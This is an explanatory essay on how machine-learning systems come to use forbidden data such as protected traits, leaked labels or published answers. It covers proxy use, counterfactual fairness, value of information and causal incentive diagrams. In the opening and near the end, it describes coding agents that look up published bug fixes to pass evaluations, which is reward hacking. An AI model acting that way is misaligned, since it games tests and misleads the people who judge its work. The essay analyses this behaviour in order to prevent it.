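# Why machine-learning systems use data they were not meant to use, and how to prevent it

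## What it means for a system to use forbidden data

In machine learning, a computer derives the rule for a task from examples instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. People who build such systems often want to keep certain information from affecting the results. A lender may have to keep race out of its credit scores, and an examiner has to keep the answers away from the system being tested. Forbidden data is any information that the designers meant the system not to base its outputs on, whether or not they said so.

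The problem occurs in different fields. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain found that a coding agent given old software bugs to repair often looked up the published repair instead of working one out. A pricing model may infer a protected trait from a customer's other details even when the insurer withholds that trait from it, according to *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022). In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) built image models that could identify a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, often where clinical experts could not.

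### How training treats information

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) explains the basic vocabulary with the example of a parole board that wants to predict which prisoners will have a new conviction within five years. An analyst gathers records of past parolees. The attributes that may help with the prediction, such as age and education, are called features, and the outcome to predict, a new conviction or none, is called the label. A learning algorithm uses these records, called the training data, to produce a model, which is a function that turns a new prisoner's features into a prediction.

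The features must be facts the board can know on the day it decides, whereas the label is only known five years later. Suppose the records also held a column that prison staff fill in when somebody returns to custody. A model could use that column to predict past outcomes almost perfectly, but the column would be blank for a prisoner who is applying now. This is leakage, which means that training or testing includes information that would not be legitimately available when the system is in use.

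Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so as to make one quantity, the objective, as small or as large as possible. For the parole model the objective might be the average error over n past parolees,

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)),

where xᵢ stands for one parolee's features, yᵢ for the label, θ for the adjustable numbers in the model f, and ℓ for the size of the error on that one case.

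Some systems can fetch forbidden data that nobody gave them, because they take actions as well as return predictions. These systems are called agents, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the textbook meaning of an agent as "something that acts". A coding agent, for example, opens files, runs programs and searches the web over many steps before it submits its work. Its objective is usually a reward, a number that goes up when it succeeds, for instance when a program it repaired passes its tests.

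A plain predictive model cannot fetch data, but it may not need to if the data it is given includes a proxy, which is permitted information from which someone could infer forbidden data. A first name on a CV can reveal gender, and so can a combination of items such as a person's browsing history, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out.

The sum above does not depend on how the model arrived at its answers. If a parole model reconstructs a prisoner's race from other features, its score improves when this lowers its error and stays the same when it makes no difference. An objective that has no term for the use of some data therefore does not penalize that use. A prohibition may still hold without being written into the objective, because a designer can remove the data or block the model's route to it, and some forbidden data has no predictive value to begin with.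 A prohibition inside the objective can also fail if it measures the wrong thing. Settling any of this requires an account of what counts as use, and the word has several conflicting meanings.

### Four retailers

In 2012 the American department store Target drew criticism for using customers' shopping to predict which of them were pregnant, then marketing baby items to those customers. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) described four imaginary retailers based on this case and worked out which of them use pregnancy status.

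One retailer with a pharmacy reads pregnancy status directly from prescription records and uses it to target advertisements for baby products. This is explicit use, and an outsider could establish it by changing the status, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the advertisement changes.

Another retailer has no such records but knows what its customers buy. Two products, say prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion, together identify pregnant customers, and the retailer advertises to anyone who has bought both. Its program has no field called "pregnancy", yet the effect is much the same. Datta and colleagues call this inferred use. An outsider who knew which customers were pregnant could still notice that the advertisements correlate with pregnancy.

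A retailer can also hold the same purchase histories without inferring who is pregnant. Suppose it advertises to people who have bought prenatal vitamins and camping gear, where camping gear is more common among customers who are not pregnant. The pair has no correlation with pregnancy. Datta and colleagues do not count this as use, even though the retailer could have worked out who was pregnant. Their reason is practical. Given enough features, the inputs taken together will predict almost any trait, so a definition based on inputs alone would classify nearly every model as using forbidden data.

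The last retailer hides what it does. It identifies pregnant customers from their purchases and sends them advertisements for baby products, but it also sends the same advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and seldom look at advertising. Suppose half the customers in each group look at advertisements, and the retailer picks the pregnant customers who look and the other customers who do not. Half of each group then receives the advertisement, so pregnancy and output have no association, even though only pregnant customers see the advertisement. Measuring that association therefore cannot distinguish this retailer from the innocent one.

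Datta and colleagues therefore put the definition inside the program. A program makes proxy use of a forbidden type of information if some intermediate result meets two conditions:

- it has a strong association with the forbidden information;
- it has a causal influence on the program's final output.

An analyst can test a suspect step by replacing it with a free variable and checking whether changing that variable alone can change the output. In the masked program, the suspect step is "bought both vitamins and lotion". It predicts pregnancy, and flipping it flips the decision about the advertisement, so the program uses pregnancy status. In the innocent program, the step "bought vitamins and camping gear" has a large influence on the decision but no association with pregnancy, so the program doesn't use pregnancy status. The definition also covers explicit use, where the intermediate result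 is the forbidden field itself.

The step and the trait must each predict the other. Datta and colleagues give the example of a postcode in which only the final digit is a proxy for race. A program that reads only the other digits makes no proxy use of race, although the whole postcode would reveal it.

Tschantz calls this association "capacity" and distinguishes it from use, since a model may never use a feature that could stand in for a trait. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to European Union law. Direct discrimination (worse treatment on grounds of a protected trait) is unlawful there with almost no defence, while an organisation can try to justify indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts a group at a disadvantage. In their analysis, a claim of direct discrimination through a proxy requires both capacity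 and use. Face photographs, for example, would probably let a model predict skin colour, but not every model trained on them does so to anyone's disadvantage. Similarly, Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race from X-rays, so their result shows that the scans carry the information but not whether a model trained to find pneumonia uses it. They write that the ability to predict race is not the important issue, though they see in it an enormous risk for any model that hospitals deploy.

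### How much association, and how much influence

Perfect proxies are rare, and a step that changes the output for one customer in a million hardly matters. Datta and colleagues accordingly grade both conditions from 0 to 1. They measure the association between an intermediate result X and the forbidden information Z by

d(X, Z) = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z),

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty left about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 when the two are independent. Influence is the probability that the output changes when the person's own intermediate result gives way to that of another person drawn at random. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate result reaches an association of ε and an influence of δ.

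In a small example, 20 of 100 customers are pregnant, and a check on purchases flags 20 customers, 16 of whom are pregnant. The two conditional entropies are each about 0.37 bits and the joint entropy is about 1.10 bits, so the association is 1 − 0.75/1.10, or about 0.32. The retailer advertises to flagged customers who look at advertisements, and half of all customers look, whether flagged or not. Two random customers have different flags with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the difference affects the outcome only for the half who look, so the influence is 0.16. With an influence threshold of 0.1, the program has proxy use if the association threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. For a masked retailer with a perfect check, the association would be 1 and the influence 0.32, while the output would have zero association with pregnancy.

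Low figures on this scale deserve attention, because a flag that is right about 92 customers in 100 scores only 0.32. Datta and colleagues trained a model to predict income from American census data and treated marital status as forbidden. They then deleted a field on family relationships that was nearly a copy of marital status, and trained again. The new model combined age, sex and capital losses into a new proxy for marital status, with association and influence each at a threshold of 0.1, which they describe as relatively strong.

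People choose the thresholds, and in practice they choose loosely. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes lenders who review features partly by eye and keep green, yellow and red lists of them, with no agreed cut-off from regulators. Even a uniform rule can treat groups unequally. Suppose a lender calls a feature a proxy when at least 95% of the people in some range of its values belong to a protected group. If the group makes up half the population, those values have to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members. If it makes up 3%, they have to be about 614 times as common, so the rule will miss most proxies for small minorities. Sharma proposes using the same ratio for every group and letting the percentage vary.

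The definition has a limitation that no threshold removes. Datta and colleagues proved that no account of proxy use based purely on what a program computes, as opposed to how someone wrote it, can have four properties that all look reasonable:

- a model uses a trait if the trait is an influential input;
- replacing an input with a perfect predictor of it leaves the verdict alone;
- so does adding an input that has no effect;
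- a model whose inputs are all independent of the trait does not use it.

A simple sum shows the clash. Suppose a program computes R + Z − U, where Z is the forbidden trait, U is a permitted field that always happens to equal Z, and R is unrelated to both. Z is an influential input, so the verdict is that the program uses it. Replacing Z with its perfect predictor U should not change that verdict. But the program then computes R + U − U, which is just R, and R is independent of the trait.

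Datta and colleagues avoided this problem by making the verdict depend on the program's text. Two programs with identical outputs can therefore receive different verdicts, and an auditor has to read the code. They also concede that many weak proxies, each below the threshold, may together have a large influence that their method misses, and that a large neural network written out in their language would be impractically long. Their definition is the most careful account available of what "use" means, but it is far from sufficient as a test for the largest current systems.

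### Which proxy uses are acceptable

Datta and colleagues leave it to human judgement whether a proxy use is wrong. They model this judgement as an "oracle" that examines each instance and accepts or rejects it. In a company, a compliance team of lawyers, ethicists and engineers might do this job. A program violates the prohibition only if it contains a proxy use that the oracle rejects.

In one of their examples, a model that predicted which pupils' grades would suffer contained the step "studies less than a certain amount", which is a proxy for drinking alcohol. They judged this acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades. A model for advertising contraceptives, built on a 1987 Indonesian survey, relied on low education, which was a proxy for religion. They found this potentially concerning. In two models for credit advertising, where health status was the forbidden information,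 they thought a cut-off on income was justifiable but a branch on the number of children in the family was possibly inappropriate.

One principle that might guide such decisions, which Weerts and colleagues attribute to Prince and Schwarcz, is to judge a proxy by why it is predictive. An insurer that uses membership of a support group for Huntington's disease benefits only because membership reveals the genetic mutation that causes the illness. A hiring model that uses an applicant's vocabulary may disadvantage religious applicants because education affects both vocabulary and belief. Prince and Schwarcz would call the insurer's practice proxy discrimination and treat the hiring model as a more ordinary case of unequal effect. The principle fits the pupils' study time well, but applying it requires knowledge of causes that an auditor will often lack. After comparing the rival definitions,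 Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" has no single clear meaning and covers a cluster of related concerns.

### Two other readings of a prohibition

Proxy use concerns what happens inside the program, but a person who says that a system must not use race may mean something else.

One possibility is that the output must not change if the person's race were different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, made this precise. Write A for the protected attribute, X for a person's other observed features, U for background causes that nobody observes, and Ŷ for the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a, and for any other value a′,

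P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

The arrow means "set the attribute to this value and let the consequences follow". To do the calculation, one first infers the person's background causes U from what one observes, then changes the attribute and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the prediction. This requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing what affects what.

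The other possibility is that the output must be statistically independent of the attribute: P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). Researchers call this demographic parity. Checking it requires only the outputs and a record of each person's group, not a causal model or access to the program.

An example from Kusner and colleagues, with numbers added, shows how these readings differ from proxy use. A car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of a certain racial group like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Let the preference for red cars be X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. Let the accident rate be Y = U. Half of all drivers belong to the group, and U has a variance of 1.

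If the insurer deletes race and fits a straight line to car colour alone, the slope is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A member of the group then gets a prediction 0.8 higher than an equally aggressive driver outside it. The model fails the counterfactual test, and its outputs depend statistically on race. If the insurer supplies both colour and race, the fitted prediction is X − A, which equals U. This prediction contains no information about race, so the model passes both tests. Yet race is an influential input, because changing it while holding car colour fixed moves the prediction by one point. Under the definition of Datta and colleagues, this is explicit use, as it is for the retailer that reads prescriptions. An order to delete the race field would therefore rule out this model and leave the insurer with the first one, whose predictions depend on race.

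Kusner and colleagues show that adding the attribute as an input no longer produces a counterfactually fair model if either the attribute or the observed feature directly affects the outcome.

Counterfactual fairness and independence agree in the red-car example, and some researchers have claimed that they always agree. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) refutes this with a counterexample. Each person's score is how far they stand above or below their own group's average, in units of that group's spread. The scores have the same distribution in every group, so they are independent of the attribute. But someone who scores 2 in their own group would, on average, have scored 2ρ as a member of the other group, where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two cases. Unless ρ is 1, the score would change, so it is not counterfactually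 fair. No data can reveal ρ, because each person is observed in only one group.

This is also the main difficulty with the counterfactual reading. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions are in general impossible to falsify, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that one must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proposes a variant in which the output must stay the same when one changes the proxy instead of the attribute. Weerts and colleagues show that a model can then count as discriminating through a feature it barely uses. For example, a hiring model may give almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject and a great deal to years of programming. Because studying computer science leads to more years of programming,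 changing the subject still changes the output.

Independence is easy to measure, but it can rule out practices that few people would object to. Lindholm and colleagues describe an insurer whose expected claims depend only on a permitted factor, so knowing the protected trait would not improve its predictions. If the factor and the trait happen to have a correlation of 0.1 among the insurer's customers, a price based on the factor fails the independence test. The insurer would then have to charge everyone the same, while a competitor whose customers show no such correlation could keep using the factor.

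Applying the three readings to the systems described so far gives these verdicts:

| System | No influential proxy inside | Same output had the attribute been different | Output independent of the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurer, colour only | Fails if colour predicts race strongly enough | Fails | Fails |
| Car insurer, colour and race | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Retailer with masked use | Fails | Fails | Passes |
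| Retailer with no use | Passes | Can fail | Passes |
| Price in Lindholm and colleagues | Passes unless the threshold is very low | Passes if the trait does not cause the permitted factor | Fails |

Even the innocent retailer, which Datta and colleagues constructed to illustrate the absence of use, can violate a prohibition in its counterfactual reading. A customer buys prenatal vitamins because she is pregnant, also buys camping gear, and receives the advertisement. Had she not been pregnant, she would not have bought the vitamins, and the retailer would not have sent the advertisement. Such changes balance out over the whole population, but for her the output depended on her pregnancy. The rule "must not use pregnancy status" therefore leaves open whether this retailer broke it, unless the rule also specifies what counts as use.

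Some of the readings do not apply outside questions of fairness. A correct fix for a software bug will tend to resemble the published fix however the agent found it, so it makes no sense to require that the two be independent. An examiner wants to know whether the agent took its answer from the published fix, and whether it would have succeeded without access to it.

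## Working out which forbidden data an optimal system would use

Before training a system, a designer who has decided what counts as use can often work out which forbidden data would improve the score. The method comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, and relies on a result about the value of evidence.

### Free information never lowers the best achievable score

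In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct for the evidence behind it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the problem through several earlier writers, including the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who described a playing card lying face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. If someone notices a mark on its back and knows that one in five of the marked cards is a court card, the chance becomes 1/5. Each figure is correct for its evidence, but a gambler would rather know about the mark before betting.

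The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard answer in a three-page note of 1967. Suppose a person must choose one of several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Write P(Hᵢ) for the probability of hypothesis i, and uᵢⱼ for the payoff of act j if hypothesis i is true. The most that the person can expect is

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Now let the person make a free observation before choosing, with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. They can pick whichever act is best for the result they see, so they can expect

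Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ|Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Someone who chooses without seeing a result must take the same action whatever the result is. Seeing the result first and choosing an action for each one can't do worse, because taking the same action every time is still an option. It does strictly better unless one action is best for every result.

The argument applies to machine learning if the acts are predictions and the payoff is the score. When race is in the data, an optimiser can still choose a model that ignores it. Adding race therefore cannot lower the best achievable expected score, and may raise it. Optimisation alone gives no reason to ignore a variable.

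Good's theorem holds only if making the observation does not itself reduce the payoff or change the facts on which the payoff depends. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the conclusion is false without such presuppositions. An exam candidate who forfeits all marks for glancing at a neighbour's paper may well do better by not looking. A penalty for using forbidden data works in the same way, but it must be large enough to outweigh the benefit of using the data.

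The theorem also concerns the best achievable score, which training does not always reach. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) gives a machine-learning version, in which the error of the best possible classifier never increases when it gets another feature. A classifier trained on a limited number of examples can still get worse, because its estimates of the probabilities involved are imperfect. Researchers call this peaking, and *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) notes that it has attracted new attention under the name double descent. An engineer may therefore have a statistical reason to drop some columns, but this does not protect against the use of forbidden data, because the columns that increase error need not be the ones the designers wanted to exclude.

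### What a forbidden cue is worth

The value of information of a variable is how much the best achievable score rises when the system may see that variable before deciding. Suppose a system has to guess the result of a fair coin flip. A permitted cue matches the coin 80% of the time, and a forbidden cue matches it 90% of the time. Whichever way the coin lands, the two cues' errors are independent.

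With only the permitted cue, the system does best by following it, which gives 80% accuracy. With both cues, the best strategy depends on the cases where they disagree. Only the forbidden cue is correct in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all cases, and only the permitted cue is correct in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so the system does best by always following the forbidden cue. Its accuracy is then 90%, so access to the forbidden cue adds 10 percentage points.

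A designer might delete the forbidden cue but leave in a copy that agrees with it 95% of the time, with random errors. The copy matches the coin when it reproduces a correct cue (0.9 × 0.95) or miscopies a wrong one (0.1 × 0.05), which adds up to 86% of the time, so it recovers 6 of the 10 percentage points lost by deleting the cue.

A copy that agrees with the forbidden cue less than 87.5% of the time matches the coin less than 80% of the time, so the best guess follows the permitted cue instead. But two such copies can be useful together. If each is 80% faithful and their copying errors are independent, each matches the coin 74% of the time, so neither is useful alone. Both are right in 58% of cases and both are wrong in 10%, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 5.8 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the permitted cue. The best policy is to follow the copies when they agree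 and the permitted cue when they do not.

| What the system may see | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Permitted cue | 80% |
| Permitted and forbidden cues | 90% |
| Permitted cue and one 95% copy | 86% |
| Permitted cue and one 80% copy | 80% |
| Permitted cue and two 80% copies | 83.6% |

An auditor who checked the poor copies one at a time would find each worthless and might leave both in the data. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* argues more generally that nobody can estimate a feature's contribution in isolation.

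### Reading the answer from a diagram

Designers seldom know such probabilities in advance, but they often know which variables affect which. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) work out how much a designer can conclude from that knowledge alone. They use causal influence diagrams, in which every variable is a node and every arrow runs from a cause to an effect. One kind of node stands for the system's decision and another for its score. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the system sees that variable before deciding.

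In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades in order to decide whom to admit. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. Everitt and colleagues assume that race affects which high school a student attends, that the school affects the quality of the student's education, and that gender has no effect on grades. The diagram contains these paths:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
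- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

An observation is material if the system's best achievable expected score would be lower without it. A variable the system does not see has value of information if it would be material if the system could see it.

To test for this, one needs d-separation, a rule for telling from the arrows whether learning one variable could reveal anything about another, given what one already knows. Clues can travel along a path in either direction, and what matters is how the arrows meet. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, supply the examples here:

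- **Chain.** A burglar sets off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. The call is evidence of a burglar, but not to someone who already knows that the alarm went off. Knowing the middle variable closes the path.
- **Common cause.** Exercise raises a person's step count and also their fitness. The step count is a clue to fitness, but not to someone who already knows how much the person exercises. Here too, knowing the middle variable closes the path.
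- **Common effect.** A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm. The two are unrelated, so the path between them starts out closed. Knowing that the alarm went off opens it, because news of an earthquake then makes a burglar less likely. Knowing about a consequence of the alarm, such as the call, also opens it.

Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is closed, and d-connected if at least one is open.

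Theorem 9 of Everitt and colleagues gives a test for whether a diagram permits a variable to have value of information, provided the variable is not an effect of the decision. The test adds an arrow from the variable to the decision if there is none. The diagram permits value of information if and only if the variable is then d-connected to a score that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the system sees.

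Gender fails this test in the grade example. Its only arrow leads to the prediction, so no open path runs from gender to accuracy given the prediction and the high school. High school passes because a path runs from it to accuracy through education and the grade. Race fails because it is related to the grade only through the high school, which is already available to the predictor, so knowing race would not improve the prediction.

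The predictions still depend on race, even though race is not an input. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that changing the variable would sometimes change the decision. The test in Theorem 12 starts by crossing out the arrows into the decision from observations that failed the earlier test. The diagram permits a response incentive on a variable if and only if a path that follows the remaining arrows leads from that variable to the decision. In the example, the arrow from gender is crossed out, but the path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains, so the diagram permits a response incentive on race.

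A response incentive corresponds to the counterfactual reading of a prohibition. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. An earlier test by Kusner and colleagues checks only whether any path leads from the attribute to the decision. It flags both race and gender because a predictor could respond to either, whereas the newer test flags only race because an optimal predictor would respond only to race.

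The university could respond by withholding the high school from the predictor. There would then be no path from race to the prediction, but race would gain value of information because none of the predictor's inputs would block the path from race to the grade. If a column that correlates with race were later added to the data, using it could improve the score.

| Variable | Can knowing it improve the best score? | Can it shape every optimal prediction? |
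|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes |
| Race, when the predictor sees the high school | No | Yes |
| Race, when it does not | Yes | No |

A designer therefore needs to check for response incentives in the system as designed, and also check the value of information to see what would happen if forbidden data leaked into the system.

Both theorems show what a diagram permits, which not every system that fits the diagram will do. A negative result on value of information means that the variable has no value under any probabilities that fit the diagram. A positive result means only that it has value under some of them. In the coin example, both cues have an open path to the result, but the permitted cue adds nothing to accuracy once the forbidden one is available. A negative result on a response incentive guarantees only that at least one optimal policy does not respond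 to the variable, and other policies with the same score may still do so.

Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that a diagram cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, that it has difficulty with causal relationships that change over time, and that somebody has to know which arrows to draw. They point out that designers know some of the arrows because they chose the inputs and the objective. Their theorems cover only a single decision, which is enough for ordinary prediction, but an agent that repairs software makes many decisions in sequence. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the test to diagrams with several decisions, provided that the decisions can be solved one at a time. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) studies cases where they cannot.

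Whether an optimal system would use forbidden data depends on its objective as well as its inputs. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, because women had applied to more competitive departments. The 2019 paper describes two hypothetical universities that have the same causal path from gender to admission and see only an applicant's choice of department. One wants to put the right number of students in each department, so gender has no value of information for it. The other covertly wants fewer women, so it can gain by inferring gender from the choice of department.

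The 2019 paper also explains how to interpret value of information for a variable that the system does not see. The system may infer the variable in part, as a fitness app infers exercise from a step count. If the diagram only approximates reality, the system may also find a way to observe it directly, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. For a coding agent, a published repair is such a variable. Knowing the repair would nearly guarantee the reward, so if the agent can search the web, the lack of an arrow from the repair to the agent in the diagram is little assurance that the agent won't use it.

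### Models that lack a predictive trait

The American lawyers Prince and Schwarcz (2020) reach a similar conclusion about insurers and employers in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They argue that a model denied a predictive trait will find a proxy for it, and that if the obvious proxies are banned, it will use less intuitive ones. If an insurer's staff cannot see genetic tests, a regulator can also forbid them to ask about family history. But a model with enough data could infer the same information from television viewing, spending and location.

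They illustrate this with an imaginary life insurer. Its model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, genetic variants that greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Members are relatively likely to have a family connection to these cancers, so membership predicts claims. The model is almost certainly using membership as a proxy for genetic risk and probably not for race, even though the higher price falls mostly on Black customers. One can check this by adding each trait to the model in turn. Once the model includes genetic risk, membership should no longer predict claims. If it includes race instead, membership should predict them as well as before.

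*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example of the same mechanism. Human reviewers give job applicants 5 points whether they studied mathematics or statistics, then unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. A model that learns to predict these scores from the degree alone predicts 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians. If the model could also see gender, it would predict 6 for men and 4 for women regardless of degree, because the degree helps predict the score only through its correlation with gender.

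Prince and Schwarcz's argument depends on the forbidden trait being "directly predictive", meaning that no permitted data available to the model captures its predictive power more directly. A trait can be directly predictive because it causes the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does, or because nobody can measure the real cause. For example, young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, so if an insurer has no good measure of care, sex is directly predictive of claims.

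Other traits predict an outcome only because they stand in for something the designer could measure. Suppose a job requires tall employees and the model isn't given applicants' heights. It may infer sex from their Netflix viewing, because sex is a clue to height. If the designer supplies the heights, the model no longer needs to infer sex. More data supplies better proxies for a trait that causes the outcome, but it can also make other proxies unnecessary. For example, if a device in the car records sudden braking, the insurer no longer needs sex as a clue to careful driving.

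Prince and Schwarcz call the use of proxies "virtually inevitable" when a trait is directly predictive. The theory supports a weaker claim. When a trait has value of information, a proxy for it can have value too, but the data must contain one good enough to change some decisions, and the single 80% copy in the coin example is not. Their Facebook group is a hypothetical case, and they cite a study of one insurer whose credit-based scores did not act as a proxy for income. They also concede that it is extremely hard to tell in practice whether a trait is directly predictive. Sex, for example, predicts life expectancy partly through hormones, partly through social roles that nobody can readily measure, and partly through smoking, which an insurer could ask about. Their warning still becomes more serious as data grows, because a larger dataset gives weak proxies more chances to add up, as the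 two poor copies show.

### How the choice of loss function matters

How much a variable helps depends on the loss function, the part of the objective that sets the size of each error. Zero-one loss counts only whether the answer was right. Squared error applies to a system that reports a probability, and it penalises the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. In the coin example, one 80% copy of the forbidden cue doesn't improve accuracy, because it never changes the best guess. It does reduce squared error, because the system can report more confidence when the copy agrees with the permitted cue and less when it disagrees. This lowers the average squared error from 0.16 to about 0.13.

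Squared error therefore makes more cues worth using. A model trained with zero-one loss ignores the weaker ones, but it can greatly magnify the effect of a cue it uses. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, a model predicts from applicants' degrees whether they will pass a hiring test. Four in five men studied mathematics and four in five women studied statistics. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. A model trained with squared error predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, so its average predictions for men and women also differ by 0.012. A model trained with zero-one loss predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. The gap between its average predictions for men and women is 0.6, of which the model introduced 0.588.

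Squared error does not always prevent this. Ashurst and colleagues describe a music course in which women and men are equally talented and equally likely to pass the final test. The model sees only an earlier test, which all talented men pass but only 90% of talented women do. With squared error, its predictions average 0.04 lower for women. Gender alone does not help predict the final result, but it does when combined with the early test result. That result is a common effect of talent and gender, so knowing it opens a path between them, just as knowing about the alarm does for the burglar and the earthquake.

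If the model may see gender, it can correct for the biased test, and the gap disappears. Ashurst and colleagues proved more generally that if the protected attribute is an input, optimal predictions do not widen the average gap between groups that already exists in the outcomes. Their proof covers loss functions, such as squared error, under which the best prediction is the average outcome for people with the same features. It extends what Kusner and colleagues found for the insurer that sees both race and car colour. The correction raises the prediction for women who failed the early test from 0.10 to 0.14, but lowers it from 0.905 to 0.903 for those who passed. The general result does not hold if somebody turns the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions with a fixed cut-off, because this amounts to using zero-one loss.

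Ashurst and colleagues also measured how often an optimal predictor widens the gap when the diagram allows it to. They generated 1,000 random models whose diagrams allowed this under zero-one loss, and another 1,000 for losses of the squared-error kind. The gap grew by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models with zero-one loss and in 16% of the others. Because the models were random, these figures don't indicate how often the problem occurs in real systems. They do show that a graphical test can be positive when the effect is small, so a positive result is a reason to measure the effect.

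### A missing prohibition and a missing goal

A well-known result seems to imply that anything left out of an objective will suffer. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could still take resources from it to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

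One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None of the four amounts can fall below zero, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Each starts at 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the optimal system raises each of those to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to zero, which reduces the total to about 14.

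The objective in this example leaves out a goal, well-being, while the objective in the grade example leaves out a prohibition on using gender. The system lowers well-being because well-being takes up resources that it could spend on revenue. Gender takes up no resources in the grade example, and a predictor gains nothing by using it, so leaving the prohibition out of the objective does no harm. The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore does not show that every prohibition has to be in the objective. A missing prohibition causes the same problem as a missing goal only when the forbidden data has value. The system can then raise its score by using data that the designers want left unused, because the objective does not include that preference.

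Even when an objective omits a goal, the designer does not always have to add it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot has to leave the unmentioned attributes unchanged, a suitable objective based on the remaining ones yields only real gains. They add that this restriction is hard to enforce when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Blocking every route to forbidden data is similarly difficult, because the designer has to know what the routes are.

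### When an optimal system would not use forbidden data

An optimal system would not use a variable that adds no information about the outcome to what it already has. Gender in the grade example is such a variable, and so is sex once the employer who needs tall staff has supplied the heights. Removing such a variable does not reduce accuracy. However, training can also produce models that are not optimal and rely on cues they do not need.

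Some data is informative but never changes the best decision, like the single poor copy in the coin example. An optimal system doesn't need such data, but this stops being true if the designer switches from zero-one loss to squared error, or if another poor copy enters the data.

A system also cannot use valuable data that it cannot obtain or infer. Once the grade predictor no longer has access to a student's high school, knowing the student's race would improve its predictions, but none of its inputs depend on race. This holds in practice only if the diagram includes every route by which information about race could reach the system.

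Finally, getting useful data may reduce an agent's reward by more than the data would increase it. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for repairing a bug and loses 0.05 for searching the web. If a search would raise its chance of success from 95% to 99%, the best policy is not to search, because the expected gain is only 0.04. But it should search if the bug is harder and a search would raise the chance from 40% to 99%. The same agent could therefore never look up published answers during a test of easy bugs, then start doing so when the bugs became difficult.

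## Why training favours easy cues, even unnecessary ones

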